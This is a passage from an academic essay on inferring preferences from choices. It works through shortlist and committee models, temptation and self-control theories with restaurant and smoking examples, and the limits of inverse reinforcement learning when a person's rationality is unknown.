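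Dan's preference for the comedy over the thriller could belong to either round. If it belongs to the second, three shortlists fit, because the second rationale may rank the thriller above the documentary, below it, or not at all without changing his choices. If it belongs to the first, nine shortlists fit, because the second rationale may rank each of two pairs of films either way or not at all. We therefore can't tell whether his second rationale favors the comedy over the thriller, although he always picks the comedy. Dutta and Horan also use the comparisons common to all fitting shortlists as a guide to a person's welfare.

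Observing more choices sometimes helps show which round each comparison belongs to. In a four-option example from Dutta and Horan, one of the two possible picks from the full menu settles this for every comparison, while the other leaves a single comparison open. The most ambiguous case is someone who always follows one ranking, because each comparison in that ranking could belong to either round. With four options, the six comparisons can be split in 64 ways.

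Akgün and Gerasimou also examined experiments in which people chose from 11 menus drawn from four options or 16 menus drawn from five. A single ranking fit most people's choices perfectly. The shortlist and attention models fit nearly everyone else's, but often thousands of versions fit the same person's choices with four options, and hundreds of thousands with five. Akgün and Gerasimou then kept only the versions closest to rational choice, such as those in which people notice the most options. This shortened the list considerably, though the discarded versions fit the choices equally well.

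Some models with several rationales leave less ambiguity. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) concerns people who adopt reasons that make their past choices look good. In that model, their later choices are enough to identify every rationale that ever affects what they choose, apart from the units used to measure it.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

A person may also decline to rank some options, like the pizza customer who keeps whichever topping he has. John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* that a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and a veto can represent any such pattern of trades and refusals, as long as the person's preferences never run in a circle. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension.

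Suppose Clara could live in an apartment near the park, near work or near her parents. Whichever one she has, she would refuse to swap it for either of the others. A two-member committee explains this if its members disagree about every pair of apartments. One member's ranking must then be the reverse of the other's, which leaves three possible committees.

| One member | Other member | Middle choice of both |
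|---|---|---|
| park, work, parents | parents, work, park | work |
| park, parents, work | work, parents, park | parents |
| work, park, parents | parents, park, work | park |

All three committees refuse the same swaps. But a friend who was picking an apartment for Clara and wanted a compromise that gave neither member her last choice would pick a different apartment for each committee.

New offers could help the friend narrow down the possible committees. Suppose Clara would leave the park or work apartment for a fourth one, but would not swap between the fourth and the one near her parents in either direction. Then one member must rank the apartment near her parents above the fourth, and so above the other two, which rules out the committee with that apartment in the middle. If she would also leave the work apartment or the one near her parents for a fifth, but would not leave the park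 apartment for it, that would rule out the committee with the park apartment in the middle. Only the committee with the work apartment in the middle would remain. If she would also leave the park apartment or the one near her parents for a sixth, but would not leave the work apartment for it, no committee of two would fit, and the committee would need at least three members.

The post also covers people whose preferences depend on how they got where they are. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The post treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different outcomes, much as we could treat steaks from a good kitchen and a poor one as different dishes. With enough of these distinctions, a committee may have to rank a huge number of outcomes.

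The number of members a realistic person would need depends on how fast the committee grows with the number of possible states of the world. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of atoms in the world, so if the committee had to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of states, it could end up with more members than there are atoms. For preferences generated at random, with a fixed chance of a direct ranking between any two states, the committee grows only as the square root of that logarithm. But a human body alone has roughly 10²⁸ atoms, so the committee would still need something like 10¹⁴ members, about a thousand times the number of neurons in a brain.

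Human preferences are surely not random in this way. A person who cares about saving lives and about beauty may refuse to rank many outcomes that trade one against the other, yet a committee of two can still represent that person. If people care about a modest number of things, a small committee may be enough. Wentworth guesses that a complete brain scan would reveal several optimizers negotiating with one another, rather than a single one. The committee theorem can't support that guess by itself, because it applies to any consistent pattern of refusals, whatever mechanism produces them.

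## A dieter who wants the burger taken off the menu

People choose between menus as well as from them. Schelling's traveler, for example, asked for a hotel room without a television. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe someone deciding what to have for lunch. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but by lunchtime she craves the hamburger. So she may pick a vegetarian restaurant.

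Suppose a dieter, Emma, can book a restaurant that serves only salad, one that serves only burgers, or one that serves both. She likes the salad restaurant best, the mixed one second, and the burger restaurant least. If she knew that she would order the salad and not mind having the burger on the menu, she would have no reason to prefer the salad restaurant to the mixed one. But we can't tell from her booking what she is avoiding. She may expect that a later self will eat the burger, that a part of her will fight for it at the table, or that she will eat the salad but find it hard to resist the burger.

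### Selves that follow one another

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proposed that a person has a different utility function at each date, which divides her into subagents by time. Emma's morning self can't control her lunchtime self, so it can only look for what Strotz called "the best plan among those he will actually follow" and book a table accordingly.

The best-known version is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Phelps and Pollak used it in 1968 for how generations weigh one another's consumption, and Laibson later applied it to a single person, as Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, recounts. The self in charge at date *t* maximizes

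*U*ₜ = *u*(*c*ₜ) + β[δ*u*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + δ²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …],

where *c*ₜ is what she consumes at date *t*. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which shrinks each date a little more than the one before. The factor β, which is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't happening now.

Suppose a burger gives Emma 4 units of pleasure at lunch and 6 units of discomfort in the evening, with β = ½ and δ = 1. In the morning both are in the future, so she counts them as 2 and 3 and decides against the burger. At lunch she has learned nothing new, but she now counts the pleasure as 4 and the discomfort still as 3, so she orders it. With β = 1, she would compare 4 with 6 both times and decide against the burger.

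This model explains why Emma would book the salad restaurant, but it doesn't explain her whole ranking. If her lunchtime self will eat the burger whenever there is one, the mixed restaurant is no better for her morning self than the burger restaurant. Strotz's model therefore predicts that she is indifferent between these two, but she isn't. She seems to expect some benefit from having the salad available, even next to a burger.

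### Faculties that share a lunch table

Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 model places the conflict within a single moment. A person has one far-sighted planner, who lasts as long as the person does, and a series of short-sighted doers, one for each moment. The planner can change what a doer wants, at some loss of utility. Thaler and Shefrin use a single number to represent this influence, which people exert through the rewards, punishments and rules they set themselves. The model divides Emma by faculty at lunch, when planner and doer are both present, and also by time, since tomorrow's doer is different from today's.

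*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Levine and Fudenberg, 2006) divides a person in a similar way. One long-run self plays a game against a series of short-run selves, and controlling them reduces utility. Levine and Fudenberg use the model to explain apparent changes of mind like Emma's, as well as experiments in which people find temptation harder to resist while their minds are busy with another task.

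### One agent who pays to resist

Gul and Pesendorfer's own model doesn't divide Emma at all. It gives her one lasting preference, which covers menus as well as meals. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where each maximum is taken over everything on the menu. The function *u* is the commitment utility, or how good a dish is when nothing else is available. The function *v* measures how tempting a dish is. At lunch Emma orders the dish with the highest *u* + *v*, a compromise between the two. The last term is the pull of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she orders it. If she orders *x*, the gap between that pull and *v*(*x*) is her cost of self-control.

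Let *u* be 10 for the salad and 4 for the burger, and let *v* be 0 for the salad and 3 for the burger.

| Restaurant | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 (the salad) | 3 (the burger) | 7 |
| Burger only | 7 | 3 | 4 |

At the mixed restaurant, Emma eats the salad because 10 is greater than 7, but she incurs a self-control cost of 3. This lowers the restaurant's value to her to 7, halfway between 10 and 4. In behavior, this means she would be indifferent between the mixed restaurant and one that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to serve everyone salad or everyone burgers.

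Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus has this form exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Three are the usual axioms of expected utility, adapted to menus. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that a menu combining two others rank between them or tie with one of them. If the axioms hold and the person sometimes exercises self-control, her ranking also determines *u* and *v*, apart from the zero points and a common unit.

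Unlike some of the other models that fit the diner's choices, this one rules out some behavior. Suppose Emma finds it harder to resist a burger and a pizza together than either alone. She then ranks a menu of salad, burger and pizza below both "salad and burger" and "salad and pizza", which violates set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such cumulative temptations but exclude them to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation. The base version of Levine and Fudenberg's dual-self model also satisfies the axioms, but they argue that the axioms must be relaxed to explain the effect of a busy mind.

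### The same morning with two people at the table

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, noticed that the single agent still needs two scales at lunch, one for what she chooses and one for what tempts her. They turned the scales into two players, a planner who cares about *u* + *v* and a doer who cares only about *v*. They suggested that the players could be Freud's Ego and Id, or the brain's prefrontal cortex and limbic system, but testing that would take brain data.

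Planner and doer each spend some resource, such as mental energy, to get their way, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. At the mixed restaurant the doer gains 3 if Emma eats the burger rather than the salad. The planner gains 10 − 7 = 3 if she eats the salad. If the doer spends *r* and the planner spends *s*, the doer's expected gain is

3*r* / (*r* + *s*) − *r*,

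and the planner's is the same with *r* and *s* exchanged. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone when both spend 0.75. Since they spend equally, each wins half the time. Emma's morning self judges the outcome by *u*, so it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

That is the value the single agent gave the mixed restaurant, and Bénabou and Pycia prove that their game and Gul and Pesendorfer's formula always agree on a menu's value. The single agent loses 3 units because resisting is unpleasant, while the divided person loses 3 on average because she loses 6 half the time. We can't tell which explanation is correct from what she books in the morning.

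A division by time can also match Emma's ranking if the lunchtime self is unpredictable. In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) let the later self maximize *v* + *Au*, where *A* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. When *A* is near 0, the later self cares almost only about temptation, and when it is near 1, it gives the morning's values nearly full weight. Emma's later self prefers the burger if 3 + 4*A* is more than 10*A*, which means *A* is below ½. She again eats the burger half the time, and the mixed restaurant is again worth 7. Dekel and Lipman prove that this match holds on every menu.

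So Emma's bookings are consistent with successive selves, with simultaneous faculties, and with no parts, and we can't determine from them which model to assume. If we do assume any one of these models, we can infer a lot about it from her bookings. For example, Dekel and Lipman show that only one distribution of later selves fits a given ranking of menus, apart from the choice of units for measuring each self's preferences.

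### What she orders

Watching what Emma orders at the mixed restaurant helps distinguish the single-agent model from the other two. The single-agent model predicts that she always orders the salad, while the other two predict the burger half the time. To tell those two apart, we can add a third dish, a chicken sandwich with *u* = 8 and *v* = 1.5.

| Model | Salad | Sandwich | Burger | Value in the morning |
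|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Always | Never | Never | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Planner and doer | 1/2 | Never | 1/2 | 7 |
| Unpredictable later self | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 7 |

The planner still pushes for the salad and the doer for the burger, so neither wants the sandwich, but a moderately tempted later self does. If Emma often ends up with the sandwich, that counts against this particular game between planner and doer. It doesn't count against every division by faculty, because the planner and doer might have compromised on the sandwich.

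These predictions assume that Emma correctly anticipates what she will do, because her bookings depend on what she expects. She may be wrong. Some people believe in the morning that they will resist the burger, so they see no need to keep it off the menu, and then they eat it.

The single-agent model also becomes more flexible if the strength of the temptation can vary from day to day. Many patterns of variation then fit the same bookings, and each predicts different lunches. Such an agent could also eat the burger half the time. Dekel and Lipman address this by looking at bookings and lunches together. They prove that if two people eat the same lunches and have the same commitment utility, but one has self-control costs and the other has unpredictable later selves, the one with self-control costs has the stronger wish to commit.

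The coin-tossing restaurant could serve as the test. Suppose Emma eats the burger on half her visits to the mixed restaurant. If she is indifferent in the morning between the mixed restaurant and the coin toss, then she is worried only about the burgers she will eat. If she prefers the coin toss, which leads to the same meals without her having to order, then she finds ordering a burden.

This test can reveal a loss in value, but not how many parts Emma has. Bénabou and Pycia leave the effort of planner and doer out of the morning's calculation, because the morning self cares only about what she will eat. If the calculation included the 0.75 that each of them spends, the mixed restaurant would be worth 5.5 instead of 7, and Emma would prefer the coin toss. But an undivided Emma would also eat the burger half the time and value the mixed restaurant at 5.5 if the burger's pull were 3 on half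 of all days and 9 on the other half. She would eat the salad on the mild days, for a value of 7, and the burger on the strong days, for a value of 4.

### Turning up the temptation

The 9 in that example is the burger's original pull multiplied by 3. If the pull is that strong every day, *u* + *v* is 13 for the burger and 10 for the salad, so Emma orders the burger. The mixed restaurant is then worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as the burger restaurant. Strotz's model predicts the same tie for a lunchtime self who simply eats the burger.

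Any multiplier above 2 has this effect. For a multiplier *k* between 0 and 2, the mixed restaurant is worth 10 − 3*k*, because resisting gets harder as *k* grows. Above 2, its value stays at 4 because Emma no longer resists. In the planner–doer game, the doer's chance of winning is *k*/2, so the doer wins every time once *k* reaches 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, use the same device to rewrite successive selves as a single agent. If a problem has finitely many dates and options and no randomness, a large enough multiplier makes the agent take the most tempting option every time. To reproduce quasi-hyperbolic discounting, they discount the next date by δ in the commitment utility and by βδ in the temptation utility. The agent then behaves like a series of impatient selves but judges the results in advance like a patient one.

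The single agent can imitate Strotz's selves, but unless the later self is unpredictable, the selves can't imitate a single agent who ranks the mixed restaurant strictly between the other two.

A multiplier large enough for one pair of dishes may be too small for another. If the burger were only 0.001 more tempting than the salad, the multiplier would have to exceed 6,000. When the options vary continuously, the difference in temptation between two dishes may be arbitrarily small, and then no multiplier is large enough for every pair. With two dates, the single-agent model can still handle this case with a separate formula for people who never resist.

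With four or more dates and continuous options, Strotz's model can fail. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives an example, based on one by Peleg and Yaari, in which a person with β = ½ and δ = 1 gets utility equal to the amount she eats.

- On day one she chooses a number γ from 0.4 to 0.8 and eats 1 − γ.
- On day two she can eat 0.4 and be sure of eating 1 on each of the last two days. Or she can eat 1 and leave a decision for day three.
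- That decision is between eating γ on day three and nothing on day four, or nothing on day three and 1 on day four.

If γ is more than 0.5, the day-three self would take γ at once. The day-two self foresees this and takes the safe option. If γ is 0.5 or less, the day-three self would wait, so the day-two self eats 1 and leaves the decision open. To the day-one self, the first outcome is worth 2.2 − γ and the second 2 − γ. She therefore wants γ to be above 0.5, but as close to it as possible. She has no best plan, because there is no smallest number above 0.5.

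The two models also differ when there is no last day. Successive selves then play a game that never ends. Today's self may keep to a diet because it expects one lapse to set off a run of lapses, or it may lapse because it expects later selves to lapse anyway. The same β and δ allow many such patterns, whereas the temptation formula gives each problem a single value. Gul and Pesendorfer doubt that this multiplicity reflects anything about real people, since a person can easily coordinate with the self she will be tomorrow.

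None of these failures would help an observer decide between the models. Every real record of choices is finite, and for any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory, Gul and Pesendorfer construct a self-control preference that fits those choices equally well.

### Half-locked savings

If people exercise self-control, their behavior can be evidence against the plain version of successive selves. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) study savings. Some assets, such as a house, are hard to spend on impulse, so they work like a booking at the salad restaurant. If a person consists of successive selves, locking up part of her money is useless as long as she keeps enough in the bank to adjust her spending. Following Kocherlakota, they show that in a simple economy such a person would hold either only locked assets or only liquid ones. A single agent who is tempted by everything she could spend today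 benefits from each dollar she locks away, even one she would not have spent.

Gul and Pesendorfer cite as evidence for their model that most homeowners also have bank accounts. This evidence is weak, since people buy houses to live in and keep cash for emergencies. The argument applies only if people use houses as a means of self-control.

Other evidence shows that people like to commit themselves, but doesn't show why. Ariely and Wertenbroch found that many students set themselves binding deadlines for class assignments when allowed to. Wertenbroch found that people buy tempting goods in small packages even when larger ones are cheaper per unit. Successive selves would do both, and so would a single agent who finds temptation unpleasant. In 2002 Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experiment that had looked for self-control in their sense, that is, for people who, like Emma, rank the mixed menu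 strictly between the other two.

### A friend at the table and a tax on cigarettes

Models that predict all the same behavior for Emma can imply different ways to help her. Suppose the burger's pull is 9, so that she orders it whenever she can, and a friend at the mixed restaurant talks her into the salad. If she consists of successive selves and the friend sides with the morning self, the friend has helped, since *u* rises from 4 to 10. If she is a single agent, the friend has made her worse off, since eating the salad with a burger in reach is worth 10 + 0 − 9 = 1 to her and eating the burger would have been worth 4. To help her, the friend needed to act in the morning, when they could have booked the salad restaurant.

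Governments face the same issue when they tax cigarettes. Keep Emma's numbers, but let the salad stand for not smoking and the burger for smoking. Suppose a tax is high enough to stop her from smoking, and ignore the money it raises. The government could adopt it in advance, or when she already has a cigarette within reach.

| Standard | Tax adopted in advance | Tax adopted when she could smoke |
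|---|---|---|
| The early self's utility | Better (4 to 10) | Better (4 to 10) |
| Every self must gain | Not an improvement | Not an improvement |
| Sum over the selves | Depends on the units | Depends on the units |
| Her own vote | Better (4 to 10) | Worse (13 to 10) |

**The early self.** Gruber and Kőszegi apply the first standard in a model of smokers with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and conclude that a large cigarette tax would make smokers better off. This standard is appealing because people may judge best when temptation is far away. But the early self seems the worse judge in Rasmusen's example of someone who commits himself to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen a year from now so that he can boast about it at a party tonight. Taken literally, the standard is also unstable, because tomorrow a different self will be the earliest one left. Gul and Pesendorfer object that a smoker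 may vote against a tax that supposedly benefits her, and that the self it does benefit is "long dead".

Laibson once proposed that a policy should count as an improvement only if every self gains. The tax fails this test because the smoking self loses, even if Emma would vote for it in advance. Adding up gains and losses avoids giving each self a veto, but it requires a common unit. The early self gains 6 from the tax. If we measure the smoking self's loss by the strengthened temptation, it loses 9 and the total is −3. If we use the original 3 instead, the total is +3. In Strotz's model the smoking self smokes either way, so we can't learn from Emma's choices which number is right.

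Rasmusen tries to avoid the problem by measuring in money. In his model, smoking gives a person 1 unit of utility now and reduces her utility by α units in the next period. He asks whether her later self could pay her smoking self enough to stop. If she can't borrow and spends her income as it arrives, her later self could do so whenever α is more than 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate. This holds even if β = 1, when the early self and the smoking self agree that she should smoke. But if she has already borrowed against all her future income, her later self has nothing left to pay with. If she is saving, her smoking self is already giving up money for the later self and doesn't want it back. With β = 1, the case for stopping her then disappears. It seems odd that whether a person should smoke could depend on whether a bank will lend to her.

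Gul and Pesendorfer judge a policy by whether the person would choose it at the time it is introduced. In advance, the menu with the tax is worth 10 to Emma and the menu without it is worth 4, so she votes for the tax. With a cigarette in reach, the highest *u* + *v* she can get is 10 with the tax and 13 without it, so she votes against it. They think it is an advantage that votes can refute the model. If it implies that smokers benefit from a tax and the smokers vote the tax down, the model is wrong. But by this standard a person can never vote against her own interests, which is what supporters of the tax believe smokers do.

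It also relies on advance choices being free of temptation. *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* argues that temptation can remove the wish to commit, and that we may never observe anyone free of it. If Emma is already hungry when she books, she may choose the burger restaurant because it has burgers. *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (2011) models a person who is tempted in this way when choosing between menus, and looks for her considered preferences in choices whose consequences are far off. Following this approach, an observer would ask Emma to book a lunch for next month instead of today.

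## Inferring values when the person's rationality is unknown

Asking Emma to book a lunch for next month is a sensible way to learn what she wants only if she judges her own interests better in advance. Without any assumption about which of her choices reflect what she wants and which are mistakes, her behavior is consistent with any preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, which stands for how much the person wants it. The person's policy π lists what they do in every situation. A planner *p* turns reward functions into policies, and it includes all the person's biases and oversights.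 (Unlike Thaler and Shefrin's far-sighted planner, it is not a part of the person and has no wishes.) A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behavior if

*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer is assumed to know π completely already, so watching the person for longer adds nothing.

Suppose Felix runs on dry evenings and watches television on wet ones. His friends think that he would enjoy running in the rain too, but that the sight of rain makes him expect half as much enjoyment from a run. Their explanation is one compatible pair of values and rationality, and the table lists four others.

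| Pair | Run, dry | TV, dry | Run, wet | TV, wet | How Felix chooses | Best for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His friends' | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Higher score, after halving "run, wet" | Always run |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fixed routine, whatever the scores | Nothing matters |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Higher score | Run if dry, TV if wet |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lower score | TV if dry, run if wet |
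| His friends', reversed | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | Lower score, after halving "run, wet" | Always TV |

All five pairs predict exactly what Felix does, yet together they support every possible piece of advice. Other pairs fit his behavior equally well, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces Felix's policy.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as whether we measure them in large or small units. Other ambiguity disappears if we can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But if we don't know how rational Felix is, watching him in new environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, because we can explain what he does there in the same five ways.

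A helper who doesn't know Felix's reward function therefore can't be sure of serving him well. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. If a helper always sends Felix running, and he scores running at −1 and television at 1, the regret is 2 points an evening, the largest possible. If the helper tosses a coin instead, the regret is at most 1 point an evening on average.

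### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most of these pairs look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived theories by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. By this measure, the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are all close to the simplest.

This is because the shortest program for any compatible pair can generate Felix's policy by running its planner on its reward function. A few more lines of code then produce the other pairs. The indifferent pair needs a planner that always outputs that policy and a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the highest reward, and the anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. If these additions take at most *c* bits, each of the three pairs has a program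 at most *c* bits longer than the shortest one. Two minus signs also turn any pair into its reverse, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish what Felix wants from its exact opposite.

The friends' pair is probably much more complex, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. A program that describes a person's biases has to include how strong each one is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. A reasonable pair would therefore include information about whoever finds it reasonable. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* likewise says that biases and preferences together contain more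 information than behavior does.

But more information doesn't always require a longer program. A program that calculates a planet's orbit from the law of gravity contains more information than a list of the planet's positions, but can be much shorter. If Felix's brain works roughly as his friends think, their pair might be the shortest way to produce his behavior. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for more rigorous support for an earlier version of this step, but expected the conclusion to hold and later found the reply convincing.

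Even if the friends' pair were the shortest, its reverse would be only a few bits longer. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a ten-bit difference would make the friends' pair about a thousand times likelier than its reverse. But the difference depends on the programming language, because we could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the friends' pair, or one in which it stands for the reverse. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like.

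When theories make different predictions, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. Compatible pairs make the same predictions, so their relative probabilities never change, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if steps like wrapping and reversing take few bits in it. Someone who designed a language to put the friends' pair far ahead would be building the friends' opinion into it.

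Other measures of simplicity have similar problems:

- Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as any program for Felix's behavior.
- Asking only for a simple reward function favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero.
- Asking only for a simple planner favors the greedy pair.
- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three contrived pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as the indifferent pair on dry evenings and the greedy pair on wet ones.

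In physics, it is harmless for two theories to make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory. But an AI that acts on a person's preferences can't treat two explanations of her behavior as interchangeable. One explanation may be that she drinks coffee only because she can't wake up without it, and would rather drink less. Another may be that she would want heroin once she had tried it, so her avoiding it is a mistake.

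### Normative assumptions

To choose between the pairs of planner and reward function that are compatible with a person's behavior, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody could deduce from behavior alone, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "this effect is a bias". Armstrong and Mindermann see the problem as a case of Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

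It isn't clear how many assumptions are enough to infer a person's values. In the comments on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one reader argued that ordinary examples already rule out many possible values. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems enough to reject the reverse of his apparent preferences. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but so many remain that rejecting them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand.

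Felix's case supports both. If we assume that he doesn't seek out what is worst for him, we can discard the anti-greedy and reversed pairs. But we still can't tell whether to put out his running shoes when it rains, because that depends on whether his reaction to rain is a bias or a preference.

Assuming that the person is learning to act optimally would settle this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes only this assumption, instead of the usual one that the person is already close to optimal. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the person's reward function, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. If Felix were learning in this sense and still watched television on wet evenings after many years, his friends would probably be wrong about the rain, but if he never learns, those evenings would not be evidence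 against them.

### What a known planner leaves open

Most methods simply assume a planner. In a common one, noisy rationality, the person is more likely to take an action the higher its long-run value *Q*, and

log [π(*a*) / π(*b*)] = *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*),

where π(*a*) is how often the person picks *a*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula to explain why behavior reveals only differences in value. It doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting all at once. If we already know the rewards, for example because a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, it becomes easier to infer the beliefs.

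Discounting makes a person's values harder to infer even if we know exactly how they discount. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people whose preferences change as time passes. In their main example, a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its size. Suppose Felix can join a gym (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). Before joining, he values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once he is at the gym, he values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he would rather go home.

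What he does depends on how he handles this conflict:

- If he is resolute, he keeps to his first plan, joins and exercises.
- If he is naive, he joins and then goes home.
- If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and never joins, like Strotz's successive selves.

Suppose we know which of these he is. His behavior still fits more than one reward function, as this worked example shows.

| Reward function | Join | Exercise | Go home from the gym | Benefits | Total if he joins and exercises |
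|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 | 13 |
| Second | 14 | −46 | −30 | 30 | −2 |

The second reward function makes everything Felix can do at the gym worse by 30. Before joining, he counts that as a loss of 15, which the second function cancels by making joining better by 15. At the gym, both of his options are worse by the same amount, so his preference between them doesn't change. He therefore behaves the same way under both functions, even with noisy rationality. But a friend who thinks delay shouldn't matter would compare the undiscounted totals and advise him to join under the first function and stay home under the second.

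Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment that eventually ends, whatever the person's true reward function is, another one fits the same behavior but has different best policies for someone who discounts the next step differently. So even with unlimited data, a helper who wants to do what Felix would do without his impatience may be unable to work out what that is.

Here new situations can help distinguish the two reward functions. If someone offers Felix a free guest pass, he has no reason to avoid it under the first reward function, since he can always go home, but he would avoid it under the second. This assumes that accepting the pass has no other value to him.

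Any planner we assume will also be an imperfect model of human behavior, as Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They work out which errors the standard models can tolerate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and these errors shrank as the model improved. Such errors matter less for a program that only has to imitate someone.

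### From one reward function to several

Modeling a person as one planner and one reward function treats them as having a single part. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss divisions into more parts, but their argument extends to them. If each of *n* parts has its own reward function *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ, the planner *F* turns the whole list into behavior. *F* then includes the rule for combining the rewards as well as all the person's mistakes. An *F* that ignores the rewards and outputs π fits the person's behavior whatever the rewards are. If we assume nothing about *F*, we can't rule out any number of parts or any reward functions for them.

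A preference for simplicity doesn't solve this problem either. We can reverse the rewards of any part if *F* reverses them again before using them. A person with *n* parts then has 2ⁿ compatible versions, and specifying one of them takes only *n* bits plus a constant. Even if we knew that Felix had one part concerned with fitness and another with comfort, we would still have four versions to choose from, including one in which both parts hate what they seem to want.

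Armstrong gives an example close to a division into parts. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. We could add a fourth description, that the agent has two parts and the switch determines which is in charge. All four descriptions fit, even though we know the agent's entire algorithm.

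### Knowing the sum but not the parts

Suppose we do know the planner, and it is as simple as possible: Felix makes no mistakes and maximizes *R*₁ + *R*₂. Let *h* be any function that gives a number to each action in each situation. Then

(*R*₁ + *h*) + (*R*₂ − *h*) = *R*₁ + *R*₂.

We again derived this ourselves, using only elementary algebra. If two reward functions together fit Felix's behavior, we can add any function to the first and subtract it from the second, and the pair will still fit.

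Suppose he can now run on a trail, swim at an indoor pool or watch television.

| Division | Part | Run | Swim | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By effort | Fitness | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| By effort | Comfort | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| By place | Indoor | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| By place | Outdoor | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | Total | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Here *h* is −5 for running, 0 for swimming and 3 for television. The two divisions predict the same behavior in every environment, and would still do so if Felix were noisy or impatient, as long as his choices depended only on the total. Asking two questions on the same morning could separate Ana's parts but not Felix's, because both of his parts contribute to every answer.

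If a helper only wants Felix's total to be high, *h* doesn't matter. When the trail is closed, a swim is the best choice under either division. As with Ana, the division matters once the helper wants to be fair to the parts. Suppose Felix has run every evening this week. The fair choice is then television if we divide him by effort, and a swim if we divide him by place.

The same problem arises if the helper gives one part a veto or changes the parts' weights. Doubling the second part's weight gives *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ in one division and *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ − *h* in the other. Since *h* can be anything, an AI free to choose it could find a part of Felix that wants whatever the AI recommends.

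*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that applies to this case. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records has at least a 50 percent chance of error in one of them. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified assumptions might tell the two worlds apart.

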